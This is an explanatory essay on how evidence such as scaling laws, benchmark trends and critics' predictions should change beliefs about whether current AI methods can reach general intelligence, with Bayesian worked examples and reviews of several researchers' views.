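# Which observations should change beliefs about whether current AI methods reach general intelligence

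## The two hypotheses and how evidence bears on them

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. Many of the largest AI companies aim to build it in the next decade, using broadly the same method. They train very large neural networks on data that people have produced, train them further by trial and error, and give them time to reason and tools to work with. Some researchers think more of this will be enough to reach AGI. Others think the method will stall before then because it lacks at least one basic idea.

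The dispute has continued despite a great deal of evidence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Part of the reason is that supporters of both views could have expected most of the impressive results. An observation favours one view only to the extent that it was more likely under that view than under the other, and judging this requires care about what each view predicts.

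### The current paradigm and the two views of it

The method begins with pretraining. A network of many layers of simple connected units makes predictions about billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "weights") whenever the predictions are wrong. A language model learns to predict the next fragment of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, says pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

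In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. Sometimes people judge the attempts. Where a program can check the answer, for example by running tests on a piece of code, the program supplies the reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might come after AGI, says that over the past year these later stages have started to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. The weights are fixed when training ends, and the model carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless something outside it keeps a record.

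Two more parts matter when someone uses the model. The first is test-time compute, the computation the model spends writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The second is the harness, software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system built around several models. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, argues for testing the whole system because that is what people use. It concedes that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

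The scaling-suffices hypothesis is that more compute, more data and ordinary engineering within this paradigm will reach general intelligence. The missing-ingredient hypothesis is that general intelligence needs at least one basic idea that the paradigm lacks.

The least clear part of this division is what counts as "ordinary engineering". Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's recipe, exactly as it stands, will not reach human-level AGI. They distinguish "evolutions" of the paradigm from paradigm shifts, such as a completely new architecture or optimisation procedure. They count much longer memory and continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after deployment) as evolutions, because large groups of researchers are already working on these with frontier-scale models. The consensus therefore does not necessarily favour the missing-ingredient hypothesis,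 since a researcher can think today's recipe is insufficient and still expect the current research programme to succeed.

The number of people working on a problem is an odd test of whether its solution is a new idea, though. Continual learning is especially hard to classify. If an AI system improves on the job because its harness stores better notes, that looks like engineering. If it improves because someone has invented a new rule for changing the weights during use, the missing-ingredient camp can fairly claim to have been right. Anyone who wants to judge which side was right has to decide what counts as a new idea before the result comes in.

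### What counts as general intelligence

"General intelligence" is as loosely defined as "current methods". Burnell and colleagues trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud; Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, coined it again independently in 2001. It has since acquired several meanings, and which observations matter depends on the meaning used.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. By that standard, the best evidence is paid work done well, however much training the system needed. Sarma and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means.

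Surveys of AI researchers have often used a stricter standard, that machines outperform humans at every task. By this standard, many successes prove little if machines still fail at one task. Small changes in wording also have large effects on forecasts. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, the median researcher gave even odds of machines reaching this level by 2047, but of the full automation of labour only by 2116. Full automation also requires the economy to adopt the machines.

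DeepMind's researchers judge AI systems against ordinary people. Genewein and colleagues use AGI to mean a system that performs at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose testing ten faculties, including learning, memory, metacognition and social cognition, and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. A system that scored below the median on even one faculty would have a significant weakness, even if it excelled at mathematics.

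A different tradition focuses on learning. Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks given more weight. No training data could cover all these tasks, so an agent has to keep learning as it encounters them. Genewein and colleagues note that evaluators should therefore score the learning algorithm over its lifetime rather than a finished model. François Chollet's measure is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On that view, a high score that took millions of practice problems is weak evidence of intelligence, even if an employer would pay for the result.

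Events in September 2026 showed that people can disagree about whether AGI has arrived without disagreeing about what a model can do, because they define AGI differently. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Two weeks later, Musser collected other verdicts in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dated AGI to the first large language models, because they could do an open-ended range of things that nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term early, replied in effect that a truly intelligent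 system should not have to consume the whole Internet first.

Declarations that AGI has or has not arrived are therefore poor evidence about the two hypotheses. Defining general intelligence as the ability to do, or learn to do, nearly all human cognitive work helps somewhat. This definition keeps the breadth of human ability as the standard, and a system that lacks some skill can still qualify if it can learn it.

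### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that fixes how much an observation should change a belief. For two rival hypotheses it takes a short form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives one hypothesis against the other before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. "Likelihood" here is a technical term for how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem*.

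Suppose someone thinks the two hypotheses equally probable, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A new model then passes a hard test, which had a 0.6 chance of happening if scaling suffices and a 0.2 chance if an ingredient is missing. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the probability that scaling suffices rises from 50% to 75%. A sceptic who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should multiply by the same 3 and end at 1 to 3, or 25%. The two people agree on how strongly the test supports scaling, but they reach different probabilities because they started with different priors.

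If the model had failed, the probabilities of that result would have been 0.4 and 0.8, for a ratio of one half, and the person at even odds should have dropped to about 33%. If failure on a test would not have lowered someone's confidence, success on it gives them no reason to raise it. A surprising result is also not evidence for either hypothesis if it was equally unlikely under both. If it had one chance in a hundred under each, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

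### Why "something is missing" is hard to refute

Evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, an idea central to the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. This is harder to apply here because the competitor, the missing-ingredient hypothesis, has many versions. One critic thinks that current systems lack causal models of the world, another that they cannot learn from little data, and these critics may assign very different probabilities to the same observation. The probability of an observation under the missing-ingredient hypothesis is the average of its probabilities under each version, weighted by how credible that version was beforehand.

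Suppose a certain achievement happens, and the missing-ingredient hypothesis has two versions (the numbers here are invented). The strict version has 40% of the weight, and under it the achievement had a probability of 0.02. The mild version has the other 60%, and under it the probability was 0.5, because the missing ingredient lies somewhere else. Under the scaling-suffices hypothesis, the probability was 0.6.

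The likelihood ratio against the strict version is 0.6 / 0.02 = 30, which is close to a refutation. The mixture as a whole had a probability of 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.308, so the ratio against it is only 0.6 / 0.308, or about 1.9. Someone who began at even odds moves to about 66% for scaling-suffices. Most of the change is within the mixture, where the strict version's share falls from 40% to under 3% and the mild version's rises from 60% to over 97%. A second, independent achievement of the same kind would then have a ratio of only about 1.2, since nearly all of the mixture's weight is now on the mild version, under which the probability was 0.5.

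A critic can consistently drop a refuted version of the missing-ingredient hypothesis and keep the general view. But the hypothesis as a whole is now less probable, and the mild version must be judged by its own predictions from then on. The hardest version to test is that the missing ingredient is one nobody has yet described, because it assigns no definite probability to any observation. A critic who names a new ingredient after each surprise should take its prior probability from the finite amount assigned to undescribed ingredients.

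Some critics do state what would count against their views. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues that general intelligence faces 23 separate constraints, so no single advance can deliver it. The paper attaches five predictions to this thesis, each with a family of benchmarks and a condition that would count against it. With so many constraints, a success on one would leave most of the thesis intact, but stating such conditions is still better than stating none.

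Supporters of the scaling hypothesis can retreat in a similar way, since they can always say that a disappointing model was too small. Their hypothesis is also a mixture of views about how much compute is enough. A failure at a given size is strong evidence against the view that models would succeed by that size, but little evidence against the view that they would succeed at a thousand times that size.

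### Four things that weaken evidence

All of this assumes that the probabilities are honest. People who assign them after the fact tend to find that they expected what happened. If a critic would have said 0.02 in January but remembers it in December as 0.5, the ratio in the example above shrinks from 30 to 1.2, which is almost no evidence. Enthusiasts do the same with failures. Writing down and dating the probabilities before the result is known prevents this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, listed things that most experts agreed AI could not then do, including carrying out multi-day projects independently and solving mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight. By the time Genewein and colleagues last revised their report, they could cite an AI-generated proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open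 problem in quantum computing. The experts' list is useful because nobody can now change it to fit later results. But it described only the limits at the time and gave no probabilities for when AI would overcome them, so it isn't enough to calculate a likelihood ratio.

A subtler problem is counting the same evidence more than once. Three independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 27 and raise even odds to a probability of 96%. If the first observation guaranteed the other two, the combined ratio would be 3 and the probability 75%. AI benchmarks are much closer to the second case. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an analysis of 591 models on twelve tests in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73. At that correlation, averaging all twelve scores reduces the variance about as much as averaging 1.3 independent scores. According to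 *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), one common factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the same data. That paper also cites a study with a lower average correlation of 0.56. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models.

The highest figure, 90% on five benchmarks, comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), but only 19 models had complete scores. The same paper found almost no correlation (0.04) between one coding test and one test of hard general knowledge, so the pattern has exceptions. It is also not obvious which hypothesis the common factor supports. A believer in scaling can read it as a sign that models are acquiring something general, while a critic can answer that the tests all leave out the same things. Burnell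 and colleagues do find large gaps in the coverage of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Either way, after a new model's first high score on familiar kinds of test, further high scores on such tests add little evidence.

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data, moves the likelihood ratio towards 1, because a model that has seen the answers will do well whichever hypothesis is true. In the earlier example, the probabilities of passing the test were 0.6 and 0.2 under the two hypotheses. If there is an even chance that the questions leaked, and any model passes a leaked test nine times in ten, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.55, and the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.4. Sarma and colleagues cite some evidence of contamination. In an experiment on MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer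 options 57% of the time. Because of this risk, Burnell and colleagues want private test questions and an independent party to audit both the tasks and the results.

A benchmark can mislead even when none of its questions have leaked. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Developers can train on tasks of the same type as the benchmark's, and the score may then rise much faster than the ability it was meant to measure. Sarma and colleagues recount that Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and entered it in a public ranking, but released a substantially different model to the public. In another case, OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its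 o3 model's score. Outsiders could not rule out that OpenAI had trained on the problems, though access alone does not prove that it did.

How much this matters again depends on the definition of general intelligence. If developers could optimise for every kind of paid work in turn and succeed each time, their systems would meet the economic standard, but this would show very little about how efficiently the systems acquire skills.

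### RAND's statement of the capability crux

Sarma and colleagues call the dispute between the two hypotheses the "capability crux" and describe it as arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. They split it into two questions, whether scaling will keep producing gains at the largest sizes and whether the resulting abilities are the ones that general intelligence requires. Language models drafted most of their report under the direction of four human researchers, who checked and revised it. The report is useful because it sets out published positions clearly, but it offers no new experiments.

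Proponents of the "continuation and sufficiency" position argue that the regular relation between compute and performance has held over several orders of magnitude, and that nobody has given a principled reason for it to fail at any particular size. They also argue that synthetic data can make up for a shortage of human text, that the breadth of large models' abilities suggests they are learning something general, and that small architectural improvements will come along the way.

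The "plateau and insufficiency" position covers a wider range of views. The most moderate is that a few targeted innovations will close the gap. This is close to what Genewein and colleagues would call evolution of the paradigm, so some of the disagreement between neighbouring positions is about labels. At the other end, critics think that fluent language involves no real understanding. An even stronger version is that current systems can neither reach general intelligence nor invent an architecture that could, so people must make the breakthrough themselves.

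Sarma and colleagues look to training runs that cost $10 billion or more to resolve the disagreement. They note that both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising. In Bayesian terms, a rising score therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1. They would distinguish the two positions by whether the improvement carries over to genuinely novel tasks, causal reasoning, and long, multi-step work. Robust performance in these areas would significantly support the sufficiency position, while performance that stayed brittle despite a massive increase in compute would strengthen the case for a missing ingredient. They assign no probabilities to either outcome, so they leave open how much each should change beliefs.

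The practical obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to design tests that distinguish real generalisation from very good interpolation between training examples. The field may also be in what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which practitioners share no standard for what counts as evidence. If so, more data may not settle whether current methods can reach general intelligence without a new way of framing the question.

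## The case that current methods are enough

### A pattern in the history of AI

Confidence in scaling began with an interpretation of AI's history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton (2019) described a recurring pattern in 70 years of research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a more general method overtakes the program by using far more computation.

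The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go some 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton expected lasting gains to come from search and learning because computation keeps getting cheaper and these two methods seem able to use any amount of it.

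This history is strong evidence against the version of the missing-ingredient hypothesis in which programmers must write in human knowledge by hand. It is much weaker evidence against other versions, because the winning methods were also ideas that someone had to invent. A person can accept all of Sutton's examples and still think that AGI needs a better learning algorithm.

Sutton appears to doubt that today's models are enough, though people cite *The Bitter Lesson* in support of them. The essay ends by asking for agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on much of the Internet contains a great deal of what people have discovered. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls that when he interviewed Sutton the year before, Sutton showed little enthusiasm for language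 models. Patel tentatively paraphrases Sutton as objecting that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and compute, plus purpose-built practice environments, to learn to use Excel or a web browser.

### Why predicting text might be enough

In 2020, after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern made the case for language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they need only train larger networks on more varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data.

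Gwern argued that a model that predicts text as well as people do would have had to learn everything people use to predict it, and asked in what sense such a model could fail to understand. Prediction is measured by how many bits are needed to encode each character of text, and people need about 0.7. An untrained model needs 8. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5, learning vocabulary reduces it to 3 or 4, and at about 2 the model's sentences start to make sense. The remaining reductions are tiny and hard to achieve. A model that chooses at random between "he" and "she" needs less than 0.02 bits per character more than one that always gets pronouns right, though any reader would notice the errors. Keeping track of who is dead, or learning that ice cream in a freezer does not melt, reduces the number even less.

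Gwern admitted that this reasoning had never been convincing by itself, since many methods would produce intelligence given impossible resources. The necessary text might not exist, or abstraction might need a different kind of network. GPT-3 made the reasoning more convincing to Gwern. It had 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), 117 times as many as GPT-2, and Gwern had expected returns to start diminishing at around 100 billion, but they didn't. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

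Contrary to one part of the argument, matching people's average score at predicting text is not evidence of matching their understanding. In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* (2024), Gwern observes that even GPT-2 seems to beat people at predicting the next fragment of text, yet it falls far short of them on benchmarks and in practical use. People apparently do better on the fragments that matter most. The more modest claim that better prediction brings more ability still holds.

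### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's errors to the resources used to train it. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla:

loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token, or fragment of text, that actually came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E, about 1.69, is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A (406.4) and B (410.7) scale the loss added by a finite model and finite data, respectively.

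For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the loss is 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so this improvement takes about 100 times as much compute and halves the part of the loss above the 1.69 floor. Another hundredfold increase would halve that part again and bring the loss to 1.75. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows about tenfold a year. If developers put all that growth into training, each hundredfold increase would take two years.

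Data matters as much as model size here, because an infinitely large model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of about 1.85.

The exact numbers are less certain than they look. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed Hoffmann's data from a published graph and found that the formula fitted it poorly. Their own fit has the same shape, but it puts the floor at about 1.82 and the two example models at 1.97 and 1.89, so the hundredfold step gains 0.09 instead of 0.12. Genewein and colleagues write that scaling laws have predicted well over a limited range, and that simple ones sometimes break down.

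In the original example, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token (the geometric mean) rises from about 14% to 16%, but the formula doesn't show what a model at 16% can do. Gwern faced the same problem in 2020. An earlier formula implied that a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would have almost 30% less loss. Gwern answered "I don't know" when an imaginary questioner asked what new capabilities this would bring.

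### Who holds the view in 2026

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has changed his position the least. In Patel's interview, he recalls a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which held that clever new methods matter little compared with seven things: compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep training numerically stable. He still believes this, and says that reinforcement learning now scales as pretraining does, with scores rising by the same amount each time training is multiplied by the same factor.

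In 2019 Amodei thought the chance of success was about even. By February 2026 he put the chance of having "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and attributed the remaining doubt to events such as war and to tasks whose results are hard to check. He goes further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he thinks another year or two of scaling will probably be enough. He also describes scaling laws there as predicting an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities, but the Chinchilla formula supports much less than that. It predicts loss, and each equal improvement in loss takes more compute than the last. Amodei sees results that outsiders don't, but he also runs a company whose business depends on his view being right.

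Other early believers in scaling have changed their views. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Gwern named in 2020 as one of the few who had seen all this coming, now calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Gwern thinks deep learning has begun to look like the final paradigm of AI, but finds its need for so much data unexplained. The 2024 essay proposes a different way of scaling, which Gwern rates "unlikely" to be right: enormous networks, small and carefully filtered datasets, and much larger adjustments to the weights at each step.

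These changes of mind are weak evidence about the hypothesis. Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working, and attributes much of the doubt to a hunch that such a crude method cannot be enough.

### Why rising scores settle so little

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the dispute as a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic. The Believer points out that performance had improved steadily over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and that OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The Believer also asks why a hard ceiling on deep learning, if one exists, would lie between mediocre and advanced reasoning instead of somewhere below common sense.

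Results like these were once strong evidence. In 2020 many researchers expected the returns to scale to run out soon, so continued improvement was unlikely under their version of the missing-ingredient hypothesis. That version has since lost most of its credibility. Many of the remaining critics are what Sarma and colleagues call "paradigm shift advocates", who regard the foundations of deep learning as sound but not sufficient on their own. Their view gives them little reason to expect loss to stop falling or benchmark scores to stop rising, so further improvement is only weak evidence against it.

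Suppose another year of rising scores has a probability of 0.95 if scaling suffices and 0.85 if an ingredient is missing (again, the numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is 1.12, so rising scores would move someone from 50% confidence that scaling suffices to 53%. A year with no improvement, which both sides consider unlikely, would have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 and would lower the same person's confidence from 50% to 25%.

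The best single record of the trend is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length, the best models have gained about 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, in Epoch AI's data from September 2026.

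The faster trend gives no sign of a stall, but it doesn't test the scaling law, because the horizontal axis is time and developers changed their training methods as well as their budgets over that period. Reasoning models could count as more scaling or as a new ingredient. If they do contain a new ingredient, the faster trend is partly evidence that current methods are not enough.

### Breadth that nobody trained for

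Abilities that developers never set out to teach are more informative. If training on broad data produces general ability, models should do well at some tasks no one expected them to, whereas if it produces only a large collection of separate skills, they should do poorly wherever the training data is thin. GPT-3's ability to learn tasks from examples was good evidence because OpenAI had not trained it for those tasks, and a sceptic in 2019 would have had little reason to expect this ability. As another example, Patel's Believer says that training a language model on computer code makes it better at reasoning in ordinary language.

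Evidence of this kind has become harder to collect. Companies now build practice environments for particular programs and workplace tasks, and Patel asks Amodei why they bother if models can already learn on the fly. Amodei answers that they want to train models on a broad range of tasks. He says early language models trained on narrow collections of text generalised badly until developers trained them on a wide sample of the Internet, and varied practice tasks should do the same for reinforcement learning. This is plausible, and it predicts that models will do well on tasks for which nobody built an environment. But outsiders rarely know which tasks those are, so when a new model is good at spreadsheets, they can't tell whether it generalised from other tasks or practised on spreadsheets.

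The common factor behind benchmark scores is ambiguous evidence for a similar reason. The developers with the most compute also train on the widest range of tasks, so scores would rise together even if every skill had to be taught separately. The Epoch index can't settle this, because it places every model on a single scale whatever the pattern in the scores. A better test would be whether general scores predict performance on tasks that no company has a reason to train for.

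### The plateaus that scaling forbids

If the scaling-suffices hypothesis is true, models should improve at every kind of cognitive work that general intelligence requires as compute grows many times over. Flat scores on any of them would count against the hypothesis, but only if the test is sensitive enough to detect progress. On a task with ten steps that must all go right, for example, a model that improves from 50% to 70% on each step still succeeds less than 3% of the time, so it would seem to have hardly improved.

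Critics have alleged several such plateaus. Late in 2023, Patel's Skeptic pointed out that Google's Gemini Ultra had used an estimated five times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored about the same on standard tests. The index shows a pause at that time. GPT-4 scored 126.2, and Claude 3 Opus, the best model eleven months later, scored 126.5. Under the Chinchilla formula, though, five times the compute would lower the 70-billion-parameter model's loss only slightly, from 1.94 to 1.88. By December 2024, the best score on the index had risen to 142.7.

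The Skeptic also cited SWE-bench, which tests whether models can resolve real software problems. GPT-4 resolved 1.7% of them and Claude 2 resolved 4.8%. These were low scores rather than a plateau, and they did not last either. Genewein and colleagues list achievements from 2026 that include AI's conversion of Bun, a codebase of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

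*larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, an older post on the forum LessWrong, went further. It predicted that GPT-3's successors would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. AI proofs of open mathematical conjectures have refuted this prediction for the current paradigm, but not for pretraining alone, because the models that found the proofs had also learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

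Adversarial examples have the best claim to be a plateau that lasted. These are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a network misidentifies them. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern predicted in 2022 that the largest vision models would overcome the problem through size alone. A note from 2025 marks this prediction "not yet proven" and adds that researchers had abandoned the question, partly because they had turned to smaller models. In the 2024 essay, Gwern wrote that adversarial examples were as powerful as ever against standard networks, more than a decade after researchers first studied them.

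Nobody has properly tested the prediction at the largest sizes, so scale may still solve the problem. A system could also do nearly all human cognitive work and still misread pictures designed to fool it. But the errors suggest that networks recognise objects partly by features that people ignore, and a decade of growth in compute did not remove that difference.

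## The case that something is missing

Many people doubt that scaling will lead to general intelligence, but they disagree about what is missing. Some think AI needs to use symbols, some think it needs to learn how the physical world behaves, and others think it needs a different way of learning altogether.

### How many researchers share the doubt

The most frequently cited figure comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Its panel on the future of AI research surveyed 475 people and reported in March 2025 that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

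Respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach, so people who expected further ordinary engineering to be enough to reach general intelligence could also have answered "unlikely". The 76% figure therefore probably overstates support for the missing-ingredient hypothesis.

The panel published about six months after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, and more than a year before AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The survey is a useful record of what many researchers believed in early 2025, but it can't show whether they were right, because the question didn't cover what AI would fail to do.

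### Symbols, world models and new abstractions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks handle symbols badly. He means something like the variables in algebra, which can stand for anything while the rule that uses them stays the same. In an early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even numbers. A person would see the rule and copy any number, but the network failed on odd numbers because every training example ended in 0.

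Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with symbolic machinery of the kind found in ordinary computer programs. He answered the title question of *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (Marcus, 2022) with "Probably so". In May of that year he listed five things he thought AI would not manage by 2029: following what happens in a film, answering questions about a novel reliably, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and converting proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. He would concede if AI managed three.

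Few critics have been so specific, but the list is a better test of how close AI is to general intelligence than of the claim about symbols. A model that can write and run Python has symbolic machinery available, and in July 2025 Marcus argued that such models had vindicated him. A believer in scaling can answer that giving a model a Python interpreter is ordinary engineering, since interpreters have existed for decades. Both sides would then claim the model's success as support for their view. Testing the claim about symbols requires setting the task without code tools and checking whether the model still applies the rule correctly in unfamiliar cases.

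Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, supports using neural networks but thinks it was a mistake to build on language. Animals and infants learn how the world behaves mostly by watching it, and can then predict what their actions will do. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerves. The total is roughly 10^15 bytes, about 50 times the text used to train a large language model. In 2022 he proposed systems that learn from video by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next, leaving out unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf.

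LeCun's best-known prediction did badly. In a January 2022 interview, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. He said that no text explains that the object moves too, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering the question correctly. The interview had made the example famous, so contamination may explain some of the success, but the models also handled variations on it. The claim that text cannot teach such facts is now very hard to defend. LeCun also believes that learning from text gives a poor grasp of physical action. That may still be true, and a question answered in words is a weak test of it. He separately argues that small errors compound over long outputs.

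François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. He thinks language models store an enormous number of small programs and can retrieve and apply them, but in a June 2024 interview he argued that the models cannot put together a new program when a problem requires one. His ARC puzzles ask the solver to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, and he expected that making language models larger would not be enough for them to solve the puzzles as people do. He wanted to combine deep learning with a search through possible programs.

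Six months later OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did well on the first version of the puzzles. Chollet accepted this as a real advance and said that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 there. His prediction had been about models that answer without a long search, so o3 didn't contradict it. As a more general standard, Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

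LeCun rejects less of the current paradigm than Marcus does. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander notes that LeCun thinks the first AGI may still be a deep-learning system, whereas Marcus expects it to need something in addition to deep learning. So LeCun could be right that language models won't reach general intelligence even if another deep-learning system does.

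### Learning from experience

In a September 2025 interview, Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that in normal use it gets no feedback from the world when it is wrong. He also thinks it has no goal in the sense that matters, because predicting the next word doesn't change anything outside the model. He wants agents that act, observe the results and keep adjusting themselves to get more reward. He expects such agents to eventually overtake systems built on human text, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

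Sutton's view is hard to test. He gave no date, and he excluded mathematics, saying that working out the consequences of assumptions is very different from learning how the world works. AI proofs are therefore weak evidence against his view. Reinforcement learning also makes the view harder to test, because a model that attempts a million programming problems and learns from the results is learning from experience, at least until its developer stops updating the weights. Sutton's objection applies fully to pretraining, but much less clearly to the training that companies now do afterwards.

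Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safe, expects the missing ingredient to be a learning algorithm like the brain's. He argues that human brains have changed little since the Stone Age, yet groups of people invented farming, writing and science without anyone to imitate. Language models learn from the records of people who had already done this. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) says he does not expect language models to scale to superintelligence and that "brain-like AGI" will be a very different paradigm. He accepts that language models may become very useful, but doubts that they will do innovative science on their own.

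He estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance disagree with him. He says many of them agree, when asked, that AI methods might change in important ways before superintelligence, but answer every other question about the future as if no change were coming. If he is right about that, surveys like the AAAI's partly measure how people answer a direct question and may be a poor guide to what they expect.

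### Benson-Tilsen and the origin of ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, set out the most general version of this case in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). He defended it against Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (July 2025). By AGI he means something that affects the world in the way humanity does, by developing ways to work things out and then using the results. This is a higher standard than doing most office work.

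The argument starts from Benson-Tilsen's prior that a strong mind probably depends on several ideas about algorithms, which a computer doesn't contain by default. In the same way, a pile of steel doesn't become a bridge once every known obstacle to building one is removed. Past ideas of this importance include gradient descent (the method that adjusts a network's weights) and universal computation. He thinks such ideas come mostly from exceptional thinkers and that many depend on earlier ones, so hiring ten times as many researchers speeds up progress much less than tenfold.

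Evolution found the necessary ideas through an immense search, and it selected genes for their effects over whole lifetimes. A genetic change that made someone think better at 20 could spread even if it had no visible effect in any particular minute. AI training mostly rewards short tasks with clear results, so Benson-Tilsen expects AI to become very good at such tasks while remaining weak at thinking that takes years to produce results.

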